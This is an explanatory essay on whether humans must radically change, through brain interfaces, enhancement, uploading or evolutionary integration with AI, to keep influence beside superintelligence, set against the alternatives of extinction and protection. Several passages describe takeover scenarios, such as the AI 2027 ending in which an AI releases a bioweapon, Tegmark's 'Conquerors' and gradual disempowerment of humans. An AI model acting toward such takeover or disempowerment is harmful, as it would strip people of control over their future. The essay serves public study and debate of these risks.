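# Extinction, Protection or Forced Adaptation: Must Humans Change to Matter in a World of Advanced AI?

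## The two-way framing and what it leaves out

Much public talk about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mentions only two possible outcomes, human extinction and protection. Protection means that humans stay much as they are while law, control over AI, or AI itself keeps them safe. The two-way framing is the claim that advanced AI must lead to one of these outcomes. It leaves out forced adaptation, in which humans survive but must change radically, in body, mind or way of life, to keep any influence over what happens. Forced adaptation is called a "third path" because it is neither extinction nor protection. The framing also leaves out succession, in which AI might take humanity's place, an outcome that a minority of writers regard as acceptable or even good.

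Most of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of it depends on alignment, the extent to which an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. On the third path, people stand to lose relevance, the power to affect what happens in the world, which a person can lack even while alive, safe and rich.

By late 2026 the question had become urgent for people inside and outside the AI companies. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days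 after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, sees a real risk that AI wipes out *Homo sapiens* by the early 2030s. *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, a book excerpt by the novelist David Brin in Metro Silicon Valley, cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI could remove half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. These are forecasts and warnings, some from people with products to sell, but if they are even roughly right, people now alive will have to choose between protecting people and changing them.

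### Who talks this way

The best-known example comes from Altman, who told a venture-capital event in January 2023 that the good case for AI is "so unbelievably good that you sound like a crazy person" and the worst case is "lights-out for all of us", as Bove reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...* (2023). Altman was describing the two ends of a range, with many possible outcomes in between, and he had earlier written an essay about humans merging with machines.

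Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, comes closer to a real either-or. He wants companies to give AI something like a mother's instincts toward humans. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). In a fuller version of the remark, in Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI*, he calls the parental arrangement "the only good outcome". His comparison leaves out human change, because it treats humans as a baby that never grows up.

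Scenario writing often uses a similar framing. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In one, a race between AI developers leads to an AI that releases a bioweapon and kills everyone. In the other, a slowdown lets researchers catch the problem, and they build a superintelligence aligned to a small committee of company leaders and officials. Rodriguez and Cox describe these endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a deal between the two governments delays superintelligence until 2040, after a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. This ending is better because AI is handled differently, and it doesn't require people themselves to change.

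Some people who speak of two outcomes still expect humans to change. In a 2025 interview transcribed in Gigafact's *Elon Musk*, Musk gave AI an 80% to 90% chance of turning out "awesome" and perhaps a 10% chance of something like *Terminator*. Just before that, he said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, could greatly increase human intelligence, and that he expected human and machine intelligence to be interwoven. His good outcome therefore includes a version of the third path. Others use the prospect of extinction to set aside the question of human change. When researchers asked experts in January 2026 how people might adapt to AI, one with ties to the Mila laboratory objected that the questions "seem premised on the continued existence of humans" (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, 2026).

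*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some systematic evidence of how far opinion clusters at two poles. It used a group of language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, it classed 106 as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. Among pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, 82% contradicted each other, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs. The interviews come from one podcast, and an "optimistic" conclusion may be only that people exaggerate the danger, not that humans will stay safe forever without changing. The study supports the impression of a polarised debate, but it does not establish that many experts hold the strict two-way framing, and probably few do.

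### When a dichotomy is false

A dichotomy is false when it presents two options as the only ones while a third remains open. "Humans go extinct or they do not" is a true dichotomy because the second half simply denies the first. "Humans go extinct or they stay safe as they are" is a false one because humans could survive without being safe or without staying the same. Someone who argues "we must avoid extinction, therefore we must keep humans as they are" wrongly assumes that these are the only two options.

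A false dichotomy can still be decent shorthand. If every future it omitted were very unlikely, leaving them out would do little harm. So pointing out that the framing omits some futures does not show that any of them is likely.

Published classifications have long offered more than two outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three groups. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The result would resemble what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose its power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much or nearly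 all human work, but people still take part in the economy, if only as owners of capital and consumers. Amadori and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp and that many experts hedge between them. The doctrines differ over how powerful AI becomes and who, if anyone, controls it, but none of them depends on humans changing.

The same holds for several other schemes. Häggström lists three ways to avoid catastrophe, though he concedes that they don't divide the possibilities cleanly: AI progress stalls, alignment proves easy, or governments impose a moratorium. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds five scenarios, with ten endings, from the speed of AI progress and the number of competing developers. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 forms of coexistence by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results, and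 notes that most involve surrendering control.

An exchange under a 2023 blog post shows why discussions of AI futures often leave out human change. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sets out five futures that range from one in which AI fizzles to one in which it kills everybody. The physicist John Preskill asked in the comments, "Where is the world in which we all become cyborgs?" Aaronson answered that "Cyborgia" was probably a subworld of three of the five, depending on whether one thinks life as a cyborg would be heaven, hell or neither. His answer is consistent with the scheme, which sorts futures by how well they turn out and so doesn't need a separate category for people who have changed. But this also means that two readers can both hope for the good world when only one of them pictures humans like themselves living in it.

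The physicist Max Tegmark comes closest to filling the gap. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises his twelve scenarios, including two in which ordinary humans live peacefully beside cyborgs and uploads. Mind uploading means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there, and the result is called an upload.

### Three questions to ask of any future

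It helps to separate three questions that the two-way framing combines: whether humans survive, whether they keep influence, and whether they stay much as they are today.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) supports separating the first two questions, survival and influence. It describes the state of the world by three quantities, (*S*, *C*, *H*): biological survival, the capacity of civilisation, and meaningful human agency. Humans might remain numerous and prosperous, with *S* and *C* high, while *H* falls toward zero. Agency here means a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions, and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It does not require people to supervise every decision. This definition is a workable test of influence, but the scheme does not cover the remaining question of whether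 people stay the same.

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, but the question of whether humans have stayed the same applies only if they still exist, so six are left.

| Do humans survive? | Do they keep influence? | Do they stay much as today? | Future | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Protection with influence | Tegmark's "Enslaved God": humans confine a superintelligence and use it |
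| Yes | No | Yes | Comfortable powerlessness | Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" |
| Yes | Yes | No | Adaptation, forced or chosen | The cyborgs and uploads of Tegmark's "Egalitarian Utopia" |
| Yes | No | No | No accepted name | Brin's human worker caste |
| No | No | Does not apply | Extinction or succession | Tegmark's "Conquerors" and "Descendants" |
| No | Yes | Does not apply | Empty | None |

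Protection covers two different kinds of life. The essay Keep the Future Human calls for hard global limits on AI's general capability, at roughly human level, so that people stay unchanged and in charge. In Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. Hinton's proposal is harder to classify. He presents the mother and baby as a case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, so he would presumably claim that humans keep influence. But a baby controls its mother only in the sense that she attends to its needs. It cannot revise the household's plans, and by the test of Sienicki and Sienicki that is powerlessness. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that one of Hinton's slides refers to humans realising "their full but rather limited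 potential".

The future in which people change radically but still lose their influence has no accepted name and deserves more attention than it gets. Brin imagines an AI master caste that keeps humans as "squishy but adaptable worker drones with supple hands". Nobody recommends this, but failed adaptation would look like it, so anyone who urges people to change should give them a reason to think they would avoid it.

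Extinction and succession share a row because they have the same answers to the three questions. In Tegmark's "Conquerors" scenario, AI gets rid of humanity. In his "Descendants" scenario, AI also replaces humanity, but it gives people a graceful exit and leaves them proud of what comes after. The two outcomes differ in how humanity ends and in the value of what follows, which people disagree about. Succession could also happen while some humans live on without power.

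Influence without survival is the only empty combination, partly because the definition of survival includes uploads and heavily altered descendants. Someone who denies that uploads are human would put a world of powerful uploads in that row. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that the end of a biological species and the end of humanity's future are separate claims, and that anyone who counts successors as part of that future must first define continuity.

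"Humans" may mean the species or most of its members. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, for example, a committee has enormous influence and everyone else has almost none. A future can also move from one row to another. Protection might begin with people in charge and then decay, without any sudden takeover, through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

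### Four claims that need different evidence

The thesis that humans must change to matter contains four claims, and people often argue for one and conclude another.

The weakest claim is that forced adaptation is *possible*. It requires only one convincing, coherent example of how altered humans could keep influence that unaltered humans would lose. Engineering and biology are both relevant here.

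That it is *likely* takes much more. Humans have to survive (*S*), staying the same has to cost them their influence (*L*), and changing has to preserve it (*K*). The probability is a product:

P(*S* and *L* and *K*) = P(*S*) × P(*L* given *S*) × P(*K* given *S* and *L*).

Someone who gives each of the three steps a 70% chance ends up giving the whole story about 34%. The numbers are only illustrative, but a person can find every step plausible and still think the whole story improbable.

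Whether forced adaptation is desirable depends on a person's values and on how it compares with the realistic alternatives. This is a separate question from whether it is likely, so a person might expect forced adaptation and still hate it.

The strongest claim is that adaptation is *required*, but "required" is ambiguous. It can mean that people must adapt if they want to keep their influence. One stable arrangement that protected people and let them keep influence without adapting would refute that practical claim. It can also mean that people ought to change, or that others may press them to. Proving the practical claim would not settle this moral one, since people may reasonably decide that influence isn't worth changing for.

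Koçak and colleagues found that speakers in their podcast material left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise, but stated 95% of their forecasts. Disputes about existential risk were mainly about forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. In disputes about AI companionship, values and definitions, such as what counts as genuine human connection, played a larger part. The third path raises both kinds of dispute. Better forecasts could change people's minds about whether it is possible or likely, but might not reduce their disagreement about whether it is good.

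### What "forced" and "change" can mean

Force in the plainest sense is physical compulsion, in which a government or an AI alters people or threatens those who refuse. Most writers who expect humans to change have a less direct kind of force in mind.

Economic pressure leaves everyone legally free to refuse but makes refusal expensive. Brin reports that Hinton fears the gains from AI will go entirely to the owners of computing power while everyone else becomes economically irrelevant. If an implant or a drug restored workers' market value, those with rent to pay would have little real choice about using it.

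A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, would ease that pressure. It would do less about loss of standing, in which people keep their income and safety but no longer matter. Others stop consulting them, they no longer hold important offices, and they keep their formal rights but lose any real influence. Someone living in comfort could still accept change to escape this.

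Economic pressure and loss of standing can both push people to change without anyone forcing them to. Under selection pressure, traits become more common when they help their bearers spread, whether or not anyone wants those traits. If firms, armies or families that adopt some alteration outgrow those that refuse it, the alteration spreads even though each adopter would have preferred a world without it.

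"Change" covers at least as wide a range. Changes to the body include enhancement, which means raising human abilities beyond the normal range with drugs, genes, devices or other means. There is no sharp line between enhancement and changes to the mind. A brain-computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer, and could in principle lead to merging, in which human minds and AI are joined so closely that they act as one agent. *Genesis* (2024), by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, discusses coevolution, in which humans would alter themselves biologically to become more compatible with AI. Uploading goes further by doing without the biological body.

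Humans could also change their institutions and ways of life, including schooling, law, the role of work, and the habit of making decisions with AI. Some of the experts in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays–Chapter 3* use the phrase "a new stage of human evolution" to describe people working together with AI. If learning to use new tools counts as change, the thesis that humans must change is true but nearly trivial, since people have had to do this with every major technology. The thesis is controversial only if the change is radical, meaning that anyone who declined it would be shut out of decisions. New institutions could require that much change without altering anyone's genes or brain. Institutional changes are also easier to reverse than most alterations of body and mind, since a society can repeal a law but a person may be unable to undo an upload.

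## The case for human adaptation

People who argue that humans must change to keep their influence disagree about what has to change. Most want to change the individual, by linking the brain to a computer, improving it biologically or copying it into a machine. A few evolutionary biologists look instead at the relationship between humans and AI. They ask whether the two could become parts of one larger living unit, which would not require altering anyone's brain. Two kinds of microbe once joined in a similar way to form the ancestor of every plant and animal cell.

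### Merge or fade

*The Merge*, a 2017 blog post by Altman, is the best-known short statement of the case for changing individuals. The merge is Silicon Valley's name for the joining of humans and machines, and Altman reported that most guesses put it between 2025 and 2075. He thought it had already begun, because phones directed what people did, social media feeds determined how they felt, and people kept improving the software that was changing them.

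Altman argued that two species will clash if they want the same thing and only one can have it. In this case, both humans and AI would want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". Merging would remove the conflict by putting everyone on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do.) He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario".

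This argument assumes that AI will want dominance, which may depend on how people build and train it. It also assumes that nobody can prevent the contest because science eventually does whatever physics allows, but "eventually" could mean a century from now. Altman's idea of a merge was also very loose, ranging from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and such a friendship would not determine which species is in charge. The choice between merging and fading also leaves out the possibility that people limit AI and stay as they are.

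By the end of 2026, Altman was himself arguing for limits. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future to it. Under the proposal, AI companies would have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. A week later, Altman said in a podcast interview that this conclusion had been hard for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept, and that he was not very confident AI could start improving itself without something going wrong for people (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

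Sam Altman is still pursuing the idea of changing people. In a post quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), he wrote that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow". He also co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory (*OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*) that a device to help people imagine and understand more was "equally important as AGI itself" (AGI is AI with general human-level ability). Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be "willing — and perhaps compelled" to augment their brains.

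Critics doubt that Altman's softer language means his views have changed. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Torres (2026) compares this with Altman's older remarks, including his 2016 comment that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and concludes that Altman doesn't expect humanity to exist in its current form for long. But augmenting people and limiting AI are compatible aims, and Altman may sincerely hold both. He also has a financial interest in both, since he runs a company that builds AI and co-founded one that hopes to sell people a way to keep up with it.

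His newer position changes the purpose of enhancement, which in 2017 was to join AI before it left humans behind. If the law limits AI's ability relative to people's, improving people also raises the limit on AI. If the limit were ten times human ability, doubling human ability would double what AI could lawfully have and leave the ratio unchanged. Altman and Brockman give no such number. As Constantin notes, they suggest measuring AI by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but don't say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

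### Left behind by friendly AI

Elon Musk's stated reason for founding Neuralink is a concern about human relevance rather than safety. When the company first presented its work to the public, in 2019, he argued that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough link between brain and computer would give them the option of going along with it. He has often said that people with smartphones are already cyborgs, limited by how slowly they can type with their thumbs.

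In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes that humans adapt in stages. He begins with tools that keep a person involved, such as image software in which an artist and an AI take turns revising a draft. He doubts these will be enough. He argues that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can detect and stop every small group with a few computers, and that people using such tools by hand could not compete with it. The next stages would be brain-computer interfaces that cut each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, then biological improvements to the brain, and perhaps finally uploading. He thinks something like this is the most natural option for anyone who wants a future with superintelligence in which humans are "not just pets".

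Buterin also argues that adaptation could improve safety. If a human takes part in every step of a decision, there is less reason to hand the high-level planning to an AI, so the AI is less likely to pursue something nobody wanted. He admits that the later steps of human adaptation may be irreversible and could give powerful people further advantages, so he would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work rather than private companies.

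Trent McConaghy, a co-founder of the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol, promotes a similar idea under the slogan "bci/acc", short for the acceleration of brain-computer interfaces. He wants companies to sell interfaces to ordinary consumers as early as possible, so that a mass market pays for the research and humans can compete with superintelligence when it comes. His plan depends on timing, because if he is right about the stakes, an interface that arrives ten years after superintelligence may be of little use.

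In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, technology policy writer Dean Ball explains how ordinary the change might look at first by comparing AI with writing. Before people could write, they could not look at a thought on a page, and they must have found long chains of cause and effect very hard to follow. Humans invented writing, which changed how they think, and Ball expects AI to do the same.

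Ball is less sure that people will cope with the results. He imagines everyone having an AI assistant with expertise in every technical field, then the equivalent of a company with ten such workers, then a hundred, then a thousand. These systems would deal with one another in ways that nobody understands in detail. He thinks augmenting human brains is probably the only way to keep up. Capping the technology instead would, in his view, require governments to police the spread of software by force worldwide, put every AI data centre under a global authority, or destroy the data centres.

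He concentrates on devices that stay outside the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and he hopes manufacturers could one day fit it into earphones. The signal is crude, but AI is good at extracting meaning from crude signals. He mentions researchers at Meta who used AI with recordings of the brain's magnetic fields to guess which objects people were picturing. With enough access of this kind, an AI might pick up the half-formed connections behind an essay someone has in mind, then research and write it in a few seconds. The example is striking but not entirely reassuring, because the AI would do the research, most of the reasoning and all of the writing.

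Ball concedes that nobody knows whether any of this would let humans keep pace, but he claims that humans "may well lose our primacy" if they do not try. He hopes people will be free to refuse, and says this worries him most, because markets work like evolution and those who merge would probably outcompete those who don't. He therefore expects governments will have to protect those who refuse. His essay is otherwise deeply sceptical of regulation, which suggests that he takes this competitive pressure very seriously.

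### A more cautious case in *Genesis*

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wrote *Genesis*, his last book, with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. People sometimes count it among the arguments for merging with AI, but Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt are much more hesitant than Musk or McConaghy. In an essay for Time about the book's themes, Schmidt and Mundie write that coexistence and coevolution with AI are likelier than extinction or loss of control if people act now. They say, "As AI evolves, and we interact with it, humans must evolve too".

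Much of the adaptation they describe is cultural. They want AI that supports dignity, curiosity and agency, and a society that gives more room to sport, creative work, the liberal arts and interpreting what AI discovers. They also ask whether humans might take control of their own evolution through self-engineering to keep their agency, but they pose this as a dilemma and do not recommend it. Altering human biology carries ethical and evolutionary risks (the book warns that humanity could split into unequal lines), while leaving exploration to AI might lead people to give up what makes them human.

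The essay gives more space to the other option, which is that if people cannot or will not become more like AI, they must make AI more like people "while we are still able". Schmidt and Mundie write that humans would have to agree on values the whole world can share and train AI on them, including the unwritten norms behind written rules. But they also expect AI agents to coordinate in ways people cannot understand, so people would almost certainly need AI to control AI, and would depend on AI supervision they could not fully check. Anyone who finds that too risky has a reason to reconsider self-engineering. This is probably the strongest support that *Genesis* offers for the third path.

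### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out every step, but the case for changing individuals seems to need five premises:

1. AI will come to far exceed unaltered humans at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Nobody will prevent this, or hold AI for long at a level that unaltered humans can match or supervise.
3. Influence follows ability, so people whom AI far exceeds will sooner or later lose their influence.
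4. People can raise their own abilities far enough, and soon enough, to keep it.
5. The beings who result will still be us, or will at least carry on what people value.

The first three premises imply that humans who stay the same will lose their influence. If enhancement works (premise 4), it offers a way to avoid this loss, and if the enhanced humans are continuous with us (premise 5), we would be the ones who avoid it. The conclusion is that humans can keep their influence, but only by changing.

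These writers rarely dispute that AI will overtake unaltered humans (premise 1), although Ball expects some limit to how intelligent AI can become. The size of the gap matters a great deal because enhancement has to close it. Asking whether human abilities can grow fast enough therefore tests premises 1 and 4 together. Ball's earphones might be enough if the gap is small, but even uploading might not close a very large one.

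The claims that nobody will hold AI back (premise 2) and that influence follows ability (premise 3) should be judged by whether protection can last. Buterin and Ball defend premise 2 by pointing to the force and surveillance that a ban would need. Altman's 2026 proposal depends on their being wrong, or at least on a few leading companies being able to agree on something short of a ban. Musk relies more on premise 3, which is plausible as a tendency, but people of modest ability often have power over more capable people through votes, property and law. Defenders of protection can therefore accept everything these writers predict about AI and still reject their conclusion.

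Premise 5 depends on whether what people value would survive the change. Torres distinguishes technologies that improve people's lives as humans from those that would turn them into something else, and puts uploading in the second group. If that is right, a world of powerful uploads would be a case of succession rather than adaptation. The five premises also leave open whether it is morally acceptable to pressure people to change.

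The case for merging also assumes that the human part would still matter after the merge. Suppose an AI alone can do 1,000 units of useful thinking and a human alone can do one. Together they might do 1,001. The pair would be extremely capable, but an employer or an army could leave out the human and lose almost nothing. A merge preserves human influence only if the human part contributes something the whole needs or controls what the whole does. Altman, Musk and McConaghy say much more about making the joined being powerful than about which part of it would be in charge. Biologists have studied a similar question, because separate organisms have joined into one several times before.

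### How separate organisms become one

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a small number of major evolutionary transitions, in which life changed how it stored and passed on information. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) notes that in their account, things that could reproduce independently before a transition can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole after it. Biologists now use the idea mainly for the appearance of new kinds of individual, as when genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies.

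The complex cell, the kind that makes up plants, animals and fungi, is the most useful example for thinking about AI because its two founders were unrelated. One was an archaeon and the other a bacterium, both of them simple microbes. The process can be broken into four steps:

1. The two microbes live separately and reproduce separately. Their early dealings were probably loose and opportunistic, and perhaps hostile.
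2. They come to depend on each other, and the bacterium ends up living inside its partner.
3. They begin to reproduce together, so that each new cell inherits the partnership. Natural selection can now favour partnerships that work well over those that work badly.
4. The parts specialise and lose their independence. The bacterium's descendants become mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have lost most of their genes. The archaeon's line gives rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole.

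Joint reproduction turns a partnership into an individual. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives the general test. Partnerships, as wholes, must differ from one another and leave offspring that resemble them, and some of the differences must affect how well they reproduce. Many close partnerships fail this test. For example, a farmer depends on a tractor, but they do not reproduce as a unit.

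How any partnership starts on this path is a puzzle. Natural selection normally explains complicated abilities like reproducing as a group, but it can't act on groups until they reproduce. Rainey's answer is that the surroundings can at first make groups reproduce, an idea he and his colleagues call ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond in which mats of bacteria grow around separate reeds. When one mat dies, cells from another drift over and start a new one at the empty reed. The mats have now reproduced, although the cells have no ability to reproduce as a group. Over time, selection among mats can favour cells that make longer-lived mats, until the group no longer needs the reeds to reproduce.

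Rainey also reports a laboratory version. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red- and green-glowing bacteria, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of the communities, discarded the rest, and started two new communities from each survivor, using about 100 cells for each. When they chose the survivors at random, the green bacteria, which grow faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. Yellow communities persisted when the researchers chose the yellowest ones instead, so selecting whole communities had overcome the green bacteria's growth advantage. Because the researchers did all the choosing and copying, the experiment shows what an outside structure can do to a group but doesn't show that such structures are common. In the human case, the outside structure might be a law, an employer or a school system.

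### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, applied this theory to AI in a 2025 opinion piece for the journal *PNAS*. In the opening, reprinted in Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they ask readers to imagine an AI system spread across the world. It does not reproduce, but it works as a unit, advising people and mediating between them in many parts of society. Competition and economic pressure could produce it even if nobody designed it as a whole. Humans might then supply reproduction, energy and bodies, while AI served as the centre for information.

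The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes three early signs as already visible: AI influences who people meet and which jobs and schooling they get, people train AI that then shapes their behaviour, and many people rely on AI for memory and decisions. These signs show growing dependence, which is only the second of the four steps in the history of the cell, and none shows humans and AI reproducing together.

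In a 2023 paper, Rainey imagined a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and gives each child a device with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. Children would then inherit AI as well as genes, and families whose combination of person and AI did better would leave more descendants of both. Rainey thought that people could bring about such a transition soon, perhaps without intending to, and he worried that somebody might engineer one maliciously.

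Rainey's later work distinguishes several ways in which such a transition might happen. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he points out that humans made AI, whereas the ancient bacterium came from outside. He calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces a new component from within and then passes it on as part of itself. He thinks people could easily miss such a transition because the new component looks like a mere tool for so long.

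Rainey considers three routes. In the first, which he and Hochberg pictured, the AI system persists and learns but has no offspring. He thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. Such a system could change which humans do well, but it would not by itself make humans and AI into a new individual. In the second, AI systems begin to reproduce and evolve on their own, and then form partnerships with humans, as the two microbes did. The partners might have conflicting interests and would need ways to restrain each other. In the third, AI is inherited from parent to child, as in the example of the family device. He regards this route as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

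A human generation lasts roughly 25 to 30 years, so selection among families could do little within the few years or decades that worry Altman and McConaghy. Rainey also gives an example that would not have to wait for a new generation. A business could store its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The new organisation would resemble its parent, and market competition could select among such combinations of business and AI. This seems more realistic than family devices, but also less comforting, because only the AI is copied and the people are recruits.

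Rainey himself warns that in every known transition, the parts have gradually lost their autonomy. Genes in a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently, and most cells in a body have given up reproducing for themselves. The lineage that starts a transition does not necessarily end up in control. Humans "could find themselves, as the mitochondrion," in an essential but subordinate role, and having made AI would not protect them. *Cognition spaces* (2026) contains a similar warning that selection could act on pairs of humans and AI through pressures "increasingly opaque to human values".

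Hochberg, who is less worried, told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable organisation. Both biologists may be right. A mitochondrion is part of a very successful kind of cell, but it does not control where the cell goes. People in that position would have changed radically and survived, but lost the influence that forced adaptation was supposed to preserve.

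According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's paper describes what would have to be true if humans and AI became one individual, without predicting that they will. Such an individual would not necessarily have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats that as a further question about how the parts would have to be organised to think as one. The theory adds to the case for adaptation by giving humans a reason to care about the terms on which they join with AI. Rainey and Hochberg hope that societies will steer the process, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) gives their two aims as cooperative integration and the maintenance of human agency. Steering would be easier before people come to depend on the arrangement.

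### Improving together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two AI researchers at Meta, object to the goal of AI that improves itself without humans. They want developers to build AI that is especially good at doing research with people. Humans would build the first system and then keep working with it on the next one, so that each side makes the other more capable. Their proposal requires neither brain implants nor a new kind of organism.

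Weston and Foerster propose that researchers write tests of how well an AI collaborates at each stage of research, from choosing a problem and designing experiments to analysing errors and developing safety methods, and then train AI to do better on them, much as companies have trained it to write better code. They expect this to be faster than pursuing AI that improves itself, because humans and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people can steer the research at every step. They use "co-superintelligence" for the stage at which AI helps people exceed their current abilities.

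This is a milder kind of adaptation, in which people would change what they know and how they work but could keep their bodies and brains as they are. Humans and AI would remain distinct partners in an arrangement that researchers chose deliberately, whereas Rainey and Hochberg describe one that selection could produce without anyone choosing it. Unlike Altman in 2017, Weston and Foerster do not present AI as a rival species that humans must join or lose to.

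Like everyone else, they expect AI to surpass humans on every measure by a large margin in the long run. They also expect successful co-improvement to produce a system that can improve itself. This makes it difficult to defend their aim of keeping humans "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of science, the economy and decision-making. People are necessary while they contribute something AI lacks, because a company that leaves them out will get worse results. Once AI can do the research better alone, the argument from speed becomes an argument against involving people. They would then be necessary only because a rule required it, and companies would have a reason to break the rule.

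That point may be close. The day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI development, partly because he thought AI might soon be able to build more powerful versions of itself. Landymore reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That allows time for some safety checks but very little for people to become more capable.

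## The case for protecting humans as they are

People who doubt that humans can change fast enough may conclude that AI developers should slow down. Defenders of protection go further and argue that people should not have to change at all to keep their place. Some oppose building superintelligence, at least until it is safe. Others accept very capable AI as long as it remains a tool under human authority. A few hope that a well-aligned superintelligence will guarantee human safety and freedom. These plans depend on different things going right and leave people with very different amounts of influence.

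### Stopping short of superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a blunt case for a halt. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they write that alignment is probably solvable but that humans are "nowhere close to solving it". They compare AI researchers with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. Alchemists could be wrong for centuries with little harm to anyone else, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first badly aligned superintelligence would leave nobody alive to try again.

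The demand for a halt has spread far beyond MIRI. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry among them. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute commissioned the poll for its own campaign.

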